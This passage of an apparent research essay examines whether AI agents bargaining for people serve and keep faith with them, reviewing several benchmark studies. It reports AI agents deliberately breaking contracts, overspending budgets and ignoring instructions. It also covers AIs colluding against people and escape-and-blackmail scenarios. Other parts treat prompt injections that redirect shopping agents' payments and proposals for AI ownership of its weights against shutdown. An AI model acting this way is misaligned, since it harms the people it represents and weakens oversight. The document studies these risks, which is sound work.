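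A balance of power among AIs would protect people from a single ruler, but not necessarily from AIs that check one another and ignore everyone else, just as a better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees. Bayesian Investor compares people's position to that of cats, which have persuaded humans to feed them and often to pay for their medical care. But owners and vets also cooperate to spay cats, and cats cannot take part in that discussion. AIs may be able to exchange ideas in richer forms than words, read one another's code and adopt a shared set of goals.

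Dispersed power therefore protects people only if some AIs side with them even when the AIs could all gain by acting together. Drexler has suggested making collusion harder by having several different systems propose answers and others criticise them, using copies that keep no memory between tasks, and giving each system only the information its task requires. According to the blog post, developers could afford these methods, but a typical developer probably would not adopt them without pressure. The post estimates a 50% chance that the methods would provide enough time to find something more stable.

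If AIs from competing companies stayed silent to cover for one another, as Duclaux and colleagues worry they might, that would be evidence against this reply. The reply would be supported if they regularly reported one another even when silence would benefit them more.

### Giving people more to bargain with

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann would also rather strengthen people than weaken AI. They imagine humans using AI and biotechnology to become more capable, or merging with AI systems. A stronger person can refuse more deals and has more to offer.

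This reply works only if the human in such a team adds something. The reader who raised the orangutans also pointed out that the best chess player in the world is not a human working with an AI. The reply would hold up well if people with AI assistants kept outperforming AI alone at valuable work, but if the same thing happened in field after field as in chess, adding a human would eventually make the team worse.

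Ownership doesn't depend on skill in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay prosperous after wages fell towards zero if they owned capital or received payments from the state. Someone who held shares in AI companies would gain from the same change that took away her job. Her shares would protect her only while courts enforced them and shareholders could overrule the managers. If people held most of the shares but could no longer reverse decisions made by AI managers, ownership would not give them this protection.

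### Security that does not depend on the attacker's intelligence

Even if an AI is smarter than someone, it needs a way to get access to what they own before it can take it. The Foresight Institute chapter discusses a scenario from the philosopher Toby Ord in which an AI gets through computer security, copies itself onto millions of machines, improves itself and blackmails world leaders. Better security could stop the AI at the first step.

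The chapter cites seL4, a small operating system core that keeps programs separate and lets them cooperate under simple fixed rules. Its developers used a computer to check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, no attacker, however skilled, can make the code violate that specification.

But the proof covers only the system it describes. The flaw that o1 found was a configuration error, a kind of mistake people make even around well-designed software. OpenAI noted that its test setup did not rely on that barrier and stayed secure, which is a good reason to have several layers of security. The reply would look much weaker if AI systems often got around verified software through its hardware, its settings or the people who run it.

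Those people may be the hardest part to secure. An AI can persuade an employee to give it access without breaking any code, and the employee may have consented. Perfect security wouldn't have helped the translator either, because nobody broke into anything.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace. They expect that companies that succeed in building human-level AI will, by default, build systems that pursue goals people don't want. In their model, people and AIs then face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting means disabling the other side, although a fight would leave both much worse off.

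Promises of peace don't make the weaker party safe. *Beyond control the strategic case for AI rights* suggests that people would break a promise that worked against their interests and strike first when the stakes were high. Such a peace holds only under narrow assumptions, and a slight shift in the balance of power could end it.

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that the law already gives such rights to corporations and states. An AI that can keep what it earns has something to lose in a war, and people who profit from its work have a reason not to attack it.

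The strength of this incentive depends on what trade with people is worth. Suppose an AI could gain 12 by attacking, after paying the cost of the fight. Trade earns it 2 a year, starting now, and each year there is a 90% chance that trade continues for another. Peace is then worth

2/(1 − 0.9) = 20

and the AI does better to keep trading. If AI-made substitutes reduce the value of what people sell to 1 a year, peace is worth only 10 and attacking pays. Legal rights make trade possible, but they can't give people anything the AI wants to buy.

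*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger rights. An AI would own its *weights* (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computing resources it needs to exist, and nobody could take these away. The paper considers the objection that a superintelligence might accept this arrangement at first because it was the safest option, and leave later. One of its replies is that AIs would also need the arrangement to protect them from one another. That seems a good reason for AIs to keep some agreement, but that agreement could exclude people. The paper also doesn't settle how to tell AIs apart when they can copy themselves, which a court would need to know to decide which copy owned a bank account.

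Giving an AI rights need not prevent people from switching it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances conflicting rights through fair procedures and could allow a shutdown in the same way. The paper accepts that an AI without rights would take less paperwork to turn off, but suggests that advanced AIs may be less willing to cooperate with people who treat them as objects to delete at will. A fair procedure takes time, though, and helps only while the people who run it can still turn the AI off.

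Property rights could also speed up gradual disempowerment. An AI that works without rest and saves most of what it earns could come to own a growing share of the economy through voluntary deals alone. Kulveit and colleagues list AI systems that effectively own themselves as one way people could lose economic power. The proposal might therefore make war less likely but a slower loss of human influence more likely.

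Salib and Goldstein's argument would be weaker if AI systems that owned property broke contracts that were still profitable to keep. It would also be weaker if such systems kept their contracts but traded almost entirely with one another, because they would then lose little if they stopped trading with people.

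## Do AI agents accept only deals that serve their principals?

Consent can be expected to make people better off only if their agents turn down bad deals. Researchers can test whether an agent does this by giving it a limit, letting it bargain, and counting how often it accepts a deal beyond that limit.

The four views predict different results. If enforced rules of consent are enough, losing deals should be rare and shouldn't keep happening to the same people. If the rules must also make cooperation worthwhile, agents should miss many good deals when promises aren't binding, and fewer when a contract binds both sides. If public institutions are needed, some people should suffer losses they can't spot or reverse alone. If consent can't protect a much weaker party, people with weaker agents should do worse, and by more as the gap in ability grows.

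A bicycle buyer with a limit of 60 can get a bad deal in two ways. His agent might agree to pay 70, which breaks the participation constraint. Or it might agree to pay 59 when the bicycle was available for 45, which satisfies the constraint but costs him an extra 14. The right to refuse protects him from the first mistake if his agent notices it, but does very little to prevent the second.

### Bargaining within a budget

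In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property, using real retail prices. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The researchers told the seller's agent to reject any price below the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent to reject any price above its budget. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price could meet both limits, so the agents should never have made a deal.

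Most models kept to the budget most of the time. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded it in 1.7% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 2.2%, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8%. Models overspent only when the buyer's budget was below the retail price. Negotiating well did not guarantee staying within budget, since OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts but overspent more often than GPT-4o-mini (2.7% against 0.4%).

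When buying with a large budget, several of the weaker models sometimes paid more than the listed retail price. This often happened because the seller's agent asked for the budget early and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. Average discounts also varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels and were smallest at high budgets. Part of that gap may exist because a buyer with a small budget can only close a deal at a large discount.

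Zhu and colleagues also compared prices in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part. When buying from DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more than another copy of DeepSeek-R1 did. When selling to DeepSeek-R1, it received 7% to 14% less.

All nine models are old by now. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, used more recent ones in a harder task. Five agents, playing organisations such as a company, a ministry and a local community, vote on a project with five open issues. Each has private scores for every option and a minimum total below which it should vote no. A proposal passes with the support of four of the five, and one agent secretly wants the talks to fail. The researchers ran some models with and without step-by-step reasoning:

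| Model | Talks that ended in agreement | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |

To check a proposal, an agent only has to add five numbers and compare the total with its minimum. Agents without reasoning often got this wrong and voted for proposals that fell below their minimum. They also reached more agreements than agents with reasoning, so ranking the two versions by number of agreements would put the worse one first.

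*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test whether models agree to deals they should refuse. Thirteen models bargained with a simulated partner whose limits the researchers knew. In some talks no price could suit both sides, and any agreement there counted as a failure. When a good deal was possible, the leading models nearly always closed one, but they differed widely in how much they got out of it.

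The assumption that agents refuse losing deals is close to true for most of these models when they have a clear numerical limit and time to reason. GPT-5.4-Mini is a large exception.

### Two players who need each other's chips

Bargaining over a single price leaves little room for creativity. Wyse and colleagues built a board game called CT-Bench to test whether selfish agents can find deals that benefit both sides. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a 4 by 4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player must use up one chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue starts with 14 blue and 2 green. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player that doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player that takes it using only its own chips keeps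 10 and scores 70.

On 20 of the 80 boards each player can finish alone, and on another 20 neither can. On the other 40, the unequal boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip. Six models played against copies of themselves: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models. The researchers told the models to be selfish and to cooperate only if it would strictly raise their own score. They also told each player both players' best routes, so that the game would test bargaining more than navigation.

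In the main version, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves and can't swap chips. Either player can break its promise. Without contracts, no model got both players above their solo scores on any unequal board. Yet a simple deal can do this. Suppose Blue pays for two of Red's moves and Red pays for one of Blue's. If both take six-move routes, Red ends with 75 instead of 70 and Blue with 65 instead of 0.

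That zero shows that the agents missed gains, which doesn't necessarily mean they accepted deals that hurt them. A Red that finishes with exactly 70 has lost nothing but still counts as a failure on this measure. When players could swap chips on the spot, both beat their solo scores on 20% of the unequal boards.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In a *tile contract*, they agree which squares each will pay for on the other's behalf. In one version the terms stay in ordinary language, and a separate language model decides before each move whether they apply. In another, that model compiles the terms into a structured record, both players approve it, and software transfers the chips automatically. A *points contract*, also compiled, instead transfers up to 20 points when a player reaches the goal. These are the averages for the version with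 breakable promises:

| Contract | Joint score as a share of the maximum | Both players finished | Both beat their solo scores on unequal boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% |
| Tiles, ordinary language | 0.75 | 57% | 9% |
| Tiles, compiled | 0.89 | 79% | 6% |
| Points, compiled | 0.78 | 62% | 10% |

Players accepted a contract 86% of the time on average, though Haiku 4.5 did so only 67% of the time. Most of the improvement under compiled tile contracts came from models that did badly without them. Qwen-3-30B rose from 0.52 to 0.82 and GPT-4.1 from 0.72 to 0.88, while Llama Maverick slipped from 0.97 to 0.96. When players could swap chips immediately, so that nobody had to trust a promise, the same kind of contract raised the average only from 0.81 to 0.84. People who favor rules that reward cooperation would predict these results.

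Contracts mattered even more between unequal models. On boards where neither player could finish alone, GPT-4.1 averaged 61 points against a copy of itself but 3 or less against Qwen-3-30B, which broke nearly all its promises. With a compiled tile contract, GPT-4.1 averaged about 50 against Qwen-3-30B.

On those boards, ordinary-language contracts lowered the share of games in which both players finished from 61% with no contract to 46%. The judging model made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, so bad enforcement doesn't explain the drop. Under both kinds of tile contract, the terms covered about 1.3 squares per player when each player needed 2. But players with an ordinary-language contract were more likely to turn down further trades, saying they already had a contract.

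On the unequal boards, compiled tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. In 49% of these contracts the two players covered the same number of squares, which gives Red no more chips than it would have had alone. So Red's agent often helped Blue without gaining anything, despite its instructions. That outcome passes the Pareto test, but it would not satisfy a principal who had asked for a hard bargain.

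Points contracts were much more lopsided. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player stood to receive anything. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, they agreed that Blue would pay 18 points for one red chip, which is worth 5 to Red. Both should still accept, because with six-move routes Red would end with 83 points and Blue with 57. When Red presented an offer as final, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average in the contract. Red may have used that tactic most when its position was already strong, so the tactic itself could be worth less. With GPT-4.1, Red also did better when both players could see each other's position and chips, gaining 12.9 net points, compared with 5.1 when neither could.

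### Choosing among many sellers

A player in CT-Bench has only one possible partner, but a shopper can usually choose among many, including some who lie. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, and pay. In one scenario, 100 customers look for Mexican food among 300 restaurants. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A complete order is worth twice its average price to the customer, but if a single item or amenity is missing, the order is worth nothing and the customer loses what they paid.

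When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may explain part of its drop. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found.

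Across all the models, agents also chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. This doesn't hurt the customer when the offers are equally good, but it means a business that replies quickly can win customers from a better or cheaper one. Bansal and colleagues expect businesses to invest in speed at the expense of quality.

The researchers then let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some cited fake awards or reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at competitors. Two kinds of text were *prompt injections*, which imitate instructions to the agent, for example by announcing a system emergency and forbidding contact with other restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this text. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though the stronger injection had some success against Gemini. GPT-4o and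 two small open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business.

Subtler influence is harder to classify as manipulation. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shoppers, measures the effect of a marketing cue as the price increase it can offset. It reports that the agents respond to only some cues, in a pattern that differs from people's, and that they strongly favour whichever option comes first.

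### A week of trades for real people

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that Anthropic ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Their agents then bargained on the company's messaging system with a budget of $100 each, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. The employees rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

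Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time for comparison. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

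The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. Their fairness ratings averaged 4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference either.

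This is the best evidence so far that people with weaker agents lose out in real trades, and it supports the case for institutions that catch losses people miss. But the stakes were small, the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and the market wasn't designed to be adversarial. Most of the measured losses were worse prices, which don't necessarily make a deal worth refusing. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact prices matter less than the gap between stronger and weaker agents. If rich buyers get new models first, that gap could persist however good the average agent becomes.

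### Four causes of a bad acceptance

An agent may accept a deal that doesn't serve its principal because it plans badly, is too eager to agree, falls for manipulation, or doesn't know what its principal wants. It matters which of these is the cause because they have different remedies.

Poor planning explains much of the evidence so far. In one CT-Bench negotiation, neither player could finish the board alone, but one copy of GPT-4.1 claimed that it could. The other copy agreed, although the researchers had given it both routes. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents work out what the other side wants but often fail to use this to get what they value most. Their final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Uncertainty also makes planning harder. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and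 colleagues, 2026) found that in one highly unpredictable setting, only 3 of 9 model pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides.

The difference that reasoning made suggests that better models should help a lot, but they won't remove every mistake. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which studies how a market's rules affect agents, includes a test of Claude Sonnet 5. In 145 of 1,650 plans, the model worked out the best bid for a different kind of auction from the one it was in. Simpler rules should make such errors less likely, and a fixed price leaves very little to plan. A capped payment mandate would also stop the bicycle buyer's agent from overspending, though it couldn't get him the bicycle for 45.

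Eagerness to agree is harder to identify, because an agent that accepts too many deals may simply have miscalculated their value. The Llama models in CT-Bench made or accepted many more trades that brought them no benefit, even though they were instructed to be selfish. Wyse and colleagues attribute this to the models being overly cooperative. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about that explanation, since what looks like a wish to please can have other causes. In its experiment, pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents repeatedly chose how much risk to take for a shared reward. The agents moved towards each other's choices, as people do, but they put less weight on their partners than people did and barely responded when a partner moved towards them.

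If models do have such a wish, developers would probably have to train it out of them, since instructions alone didn't stop the Llama models. A marketplace could still reduce the harm by holding all offers for a minute and showing them together in random order, so that replying first would no longer win the sale. A human check would help less, because a person who sees only the offer the agent chose can't tell that it ignored two better ones.

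Better models are already harder to manipulate, at least with the crude tricks that Bansal and colleagues tried. But sellers adapt, and testing a model on a fixed set of tricks can't show how it would do against a seller that tries thousands of new ones on it. Protocols can limit the damage by requiring sellers to state prices and features in a fixed format and by checking certificates with their issuers. Bansal and colleagues also recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes purchases. A person would see through a message about a system emergency in a restaurant listing, but fake awards and invented reviews fool people too.

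Of the reasons agents accept bad deals, missing information is the only one that better reasoning can't fix. One participant in Project Deal found that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but didn't know he had that snowboard. Better models might ask better questions in the interview, and access to his past purchases would have helped, though it would have reduced his privacy. It would have been simpler for the agent to ask him before buying. No protocol could have detected the mistake, because the sale was valid in every respect.

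A human check is therefore most useful when the principal knows something the agent doesn't, and least useful for judging price, as the Project Deal ratings suggest. People could also do the bargaining themselves and have AI look for improvements. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of paid participants negotiate an agreement. An AI system then asks both what they want and proposes a better version, which each can adopt or reject. If either rejects it, the original agreement stands, so a person who understands both versions risks little by considering the new one. But bargaining takes more of people's time, which most of them hoped an agent would save.

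### A test that could settle the question

None of these studies combines real principals, the newest models and sellers who are trying to cheat. A decisive trial would need all three. Researchers would privately record each person's limits beforehand and assign stronger and weaker agents at random. They would include some markets in which every available deal is bad, and pay some sellers according to how much they extracted from buyers. Afterwards they would show each person the offers their agent had passed over and ask which deals they would cancel.

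If people wanted to cancel very few deals, even those between a weak agent and a strong one, the argument that consent shows benefit would have passed its hardest test. If cancellations were rare between equal agents but rose steadily with the gap in ability, a right to refuse would mainly protect people who could afford a good agent. The researchers could then repeat the trial with spending caps, compiled contracts and simultaneous offers. If cancellations between unequal agents fell to the rate between equal ones, better rules would be enough to protect people with weaker agents. Otherwise, those people would need a better agent or somebody with the power to reverse their deals.

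## Do AI agents keep agreements they are free to leave?

A deal with good terms is worth nothing to the bicycle buyer if the seller's agent takes his money and keeps the bicycle. The agent might also back out openly before any money moves, perhaps because a better offer has come in. The buyer loses 50 if the agent cheats, but only some time if it backs out. Many models of cooperation leave out this difference because their players can only cooperate or defect. A model of voluntary agreements must also let players walk away.

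### A dilemma with a way out

In the *optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player can cooperate, defect or exit. If either exits, there is no deal and both get a fixed exit payoff, σ. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, use these payoffs, with σ between 0 and 1:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | σ, σ |
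| A defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | σ, σ |
| A exits | σ, σ | σ, σ | σ, σ |

Suppose σ is 0.3, and players in a large population copy whoever earns more. If everyone cooperates, they all get 1, but a lone defector gets 2, so defection spreads. Once nearly everyone defects, they earn about 0, and those who exit do better with 0.3. When nearly everyone exits, a few cooperators risk little, because they get 0.3 from any partner who exits and 1 when they meet each other. Cooperation then spreads until defectors return to exploit it. The option to exit therefore prevents permanent defection without making cooperation permanent. Song and Han take this cycle from Hauert and colleagues, who described it in 2002 for games in which group members contribute to a common pool.

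### Promising and then leaving

Song and Han add a stage before the game in which each player decides whether to accept a joint commitment, which takes effect only if both accept. Maintaining the commitment slightly lowers each player's payoff, but nothing forces either of them to honour it. A strategy specifies whether the player accepts and which of three actions it takes with and without a commitment, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 strategies. One is to accept, cooperate if the other player has also accepted, and defect otherwise. Another is to accept and then always defect.

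Song and Han calculated how often each strategy would prevail among 100 players who tend to copy those who earn more. The freedom to exit made players slightly more willing to commit than in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, unless the exit payoff was so high that the game was hardly worth playing. But it did not make them keep their promises. When committing had even a small cost, cooperation fell almost to zero, and exit became more common as its payoff rose. This is because promising doesn't change the incentives. A player still gains 1 by defecting against a partner who stays in the game, and a player who expects to be cheated would rather exit and take σ.

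An institution can change these incentives by rewarding players who honour the commitment. Under Song and Han's strict rule, only players who commit and then cooperate get the reward. Under their flexible rule, players who commit and then exit get it too. Suppose the reward is 1.2 and σ is 0.6. Cooperating now beats defecting under both rules, because the reward is larger than the 1 that a defector gains. A player still has to choose between cooperating and leaving. If it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *p* and otherwise defect, its expected payoffs, before the cost of committing, are:

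Cooperate: *p* − (1 − *p*) + 1.2 = 2*p* + 0.2

Exit under the strict rule: 0.6

Exit under the flexible rule: 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8

Under the strict rule, cooperating is better if *p* is above 0.2. Under the flexible rule, *p* has to be above 0.8, and a larger reward wouldn't help, because the player gets it either way.

In Song and Han's calculations, the strict rule produced more cooperation than the flexible rule. With an exit payoff of 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to turn a mostly defecting population into a mostly cooperating one. The flexible rule attracted players who committed, collected the reward and left, but it gave the population a higher total payoff when the exit payoff was high and the reward budget was small. When the cost of committing rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the strict rule did better in more cases.

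An agent marketplace could face a similar choice. It could return a seller's deposit unless she cheats, or return it only if she delivers. The second rule would lead to more completed sales, but it would also push sellers to go through with deals that both sides might be better off cancelling.

### A catering contract that nobody enforces

ContractSim, a test by Sajja and colleagues, gives language models a contract in plain English, whereas Song and Han's players copy successful players without reading a contract. A customer with a budget of $200 orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer for 11 weeks. The customer pays one week, and the caterer buys ingredients and cooks the next. In the most uncertain versions, ingredient prices can triple, up to half an order may fail to arrive, and stock spoils. Only the caterer can see when these things happen. The two sides can't talk or renegotiate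 once the contract begins, and the only penalty for breaking it is that the other party may stop cooperating.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol first negotiated contracts in all nine pairings. They agreed in 159 of 162 talks, and about 85% of the agreements could be expected to benefit both sides. In the four less uncertain versions, every pairing's contracts were mutually beneficial. In the two most uncertain versions, this was true of only seven pairings in one and three in the other.

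None of the contracts included a clause for missed deliveries or payments, though such clauses could have made both sides better off. A simple program that started with a high demand and gradually lowered it outperformed the models, and its lead grew as uncertainty increased.

Sajja and colleagues tested whether agents keep contracts by giving them 180 ready-made ones and pairing them with scripted partners. The most important partner is the *conditional complier*. It earns as much as it can within the contract's terms until it sees the other side violate them, then pays or produces nothing for the rest of the contract. It therefore offers the other side a good deal but can't be cheated repeatedly. It can still break a contract through bad luck, and did so in 2.8% of the games it played as the caterer.

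The language models broke contracts with this partner far more often. Sajja and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning and judge whether each one's first breach was deliberate:

| Model | Broke the contract as customer | Of those, deliberate | Broke the contract as caterer | Of those, deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
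| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |

These are breaches by an agent whose partner had not broken the contract first. The figures for deliberate breaches exclude those without usable reasoning, including 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as customer. Most of Gemini's breaches as caterer were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients or cash. But the difficulty of fulfilling contracts doesn't explain the overall pattern. In the uncertain versions, agents broke contracts about as often when a careful party could fulfil them 95% of the time as when it could fulfil them only 55% of the time.

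### Breaking a contract near the end

GPT-5.6 Sol usually paid until it had received all the food and then withheld the final payment, when the caterer had nothing left to withhold in return. It kept to the contract in 83% of its turns, or about five payments out of six.

Caterers could face a similar temptation earlier. In one contract, the customer pays $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6, a total of $180, for five equal deliveries. After the fourth payment, the caterer has received $173 and still owes two deliveries. The ingredients for those would cost about $48 at average prices, but the customer owes only $7 more. A caterer that cares only about profit would stop there. In one game that Sajja and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5 similarly delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately broke the contract. Matching payments more closely to deliveries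 would have made this less tempting, though whoever acts last could still gain by cheating.

Breaking contracts paid, but not by much. As a customer, the conditional complier gained an average of $144 over having no contract, counting both the food's value and the money left over. GPT-5.6 Sol gained $166, or $22 more. Suppose the caterer would refuse all future contracts after a breach, and *δ* is the chance of another contract each time. Keeping the agreement is then at least as good if:

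144/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 166

This holds when *δ* is about 13% or more, so even with a small prospect of repeat business, a selfish customer should have made the last payment.

The models also cheated much less than they could have. With a customer that always pays, a caterer that took the money and cooked nothing would have made an average profit of $145. The three models made between $44 and $64, and broke the contract about as often as they did with the conditional complier. They couldn't know which kind of partner they had, so caution may explain part of this. All three mostly performed their contracts, but the risk of a breach is greatest when one side has already received what it wanted.

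When the partner never paid or delivered anything, the models nearly always stopped cooperating, but some took longer than others. GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing as a caterer, while Claude Opus 5 lost an average of $19.60, a large sum for a business that starts with $20 or $40.

Sajja and colleagues also ask whether a selfish agent should plan to keep its word if others can see its plan before they sign. If a customer plans to pay nothing, no sensible caterer will accept the contract, so the customer does better by planning to pay and sticking to it. This argument is weaker for small breaches, because a caterer that foresees a customer withholding only the last $6 may still prefer the contract to no contract. So even agents that can read each other's code may need another way to prevent minor cheating.

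### What a sentence in the prompt changed

Sajja and colleagues instructed the agents to maximise their own profit or utility. In a second round of tests, the researchers added an instruction to avoid breaking the contract unless the other side did so first. In another version, they told agents that the game was repeated and that a violation might cost them future contracts. With additions like these, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Telling the agents to plan ahead made no significant difference.

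Keeping contracts lowered the agents' profits. With both additions, customers' results fell towards those of the conditional complier, a scripted program, and caterers did substantially worse than it. Most of the customers' advantage had therefore come from breaking contracts. The caterers were also less skilled than the program at making an honest profit under uncertainty.

The warning about lost contracts was never carried out, because no further contracts followed. The experiment shows that these models respond to a stated consequence, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to design real ones. It doesn't show how they would behave after learning from experience that the consequence never came. A company could put the same warning in its agent's instructions, but its trading partners usually can't see those instructions, and the company earns more if it leaves the warning out.

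The story around the contract also affected how often some models broke it. Sajja and colleagues presented one of the uncertain versions as hotel cleaning and as AI hosting, with larger sums of money but the same game. Averaged across both roles and all partners, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32% of catering games, 44% of cleaning games and 57% of AI hosting games. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates in the same three settings were 58%, 63% and 70%, while Gemini's hardly changed. A breach rate from one simulated business therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in another.

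Another limitation is that the agents were carrying out contracts someone else had written. People are often more reluctant to break promises they made themselves, and AI agents might be too. The partners were also scripted, so the results don't show how two language models would respond to each other's behaviour over time.

### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues did have language models play one another. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played in every combination, made more than 50,000 decisions in total, and had instructions to maximise their own points. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, there were three other games:

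- **Public goods.** Each of three players keeps 1 point or puts it in a pool, which grows by half and goes to all three equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute, but each does better by keeping the point.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other, so selfish players end up at 2.
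- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to give a business more money, and the business decides whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, each gets 10. If the business keeps the returns, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0.

Without any mechanism, the models nearly always defected, except for GPT-4o, the oldest, which still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added the four mechanisms whose theory they had worked out, which are repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. The table gives the models' average payoff on a scale from 0, if everyone defects, to 100, if everyone cooperates:

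| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Same partners every round | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| New partners, with a short record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| New partners, with a longer record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

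The models designed the mediators and contracts. Each player proposed one, the group voted, and each player was then free to use or refuse the winner. If everyone accepted a contract, the game collected the payments automatically. The group often needed only one good proposal. Players accepted winning contracts more reliably than they delegated to winning mediators, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate.

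Contracts protected some models better than others. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everybody had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These averages varied widely across three runs, but they suggest that an enforced contract can benefit the group while leaving one member worse off. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

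A third model, GPT-5.2, also judged the reasons the agents gave. Under every mechanism, the most common reasons concerned the agents' own payoffs and which strategies would be stable. Trust was a common reason only when there were further rounds to play. The agents seem to have cooperated mainly because the mechanisms made it worthwhile.

### When partners change

Payoffs on this scale were at best about half as high with new partners as with old ones. This difference is the most important result for markets, where agents often deal with strangers. In both cases there was an 80% chance of another round and agents could see the last three rounds, which should have been enough to support cooperation.

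Defection was partly self-perpetuating. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. An agent that punishes a cheat by defecting also gets a defection on its own record. In theory, a longer record that covers partners' earlier partners solves this problem, but the models did slightly worse with it, perhaps because they had trouble using so much history.

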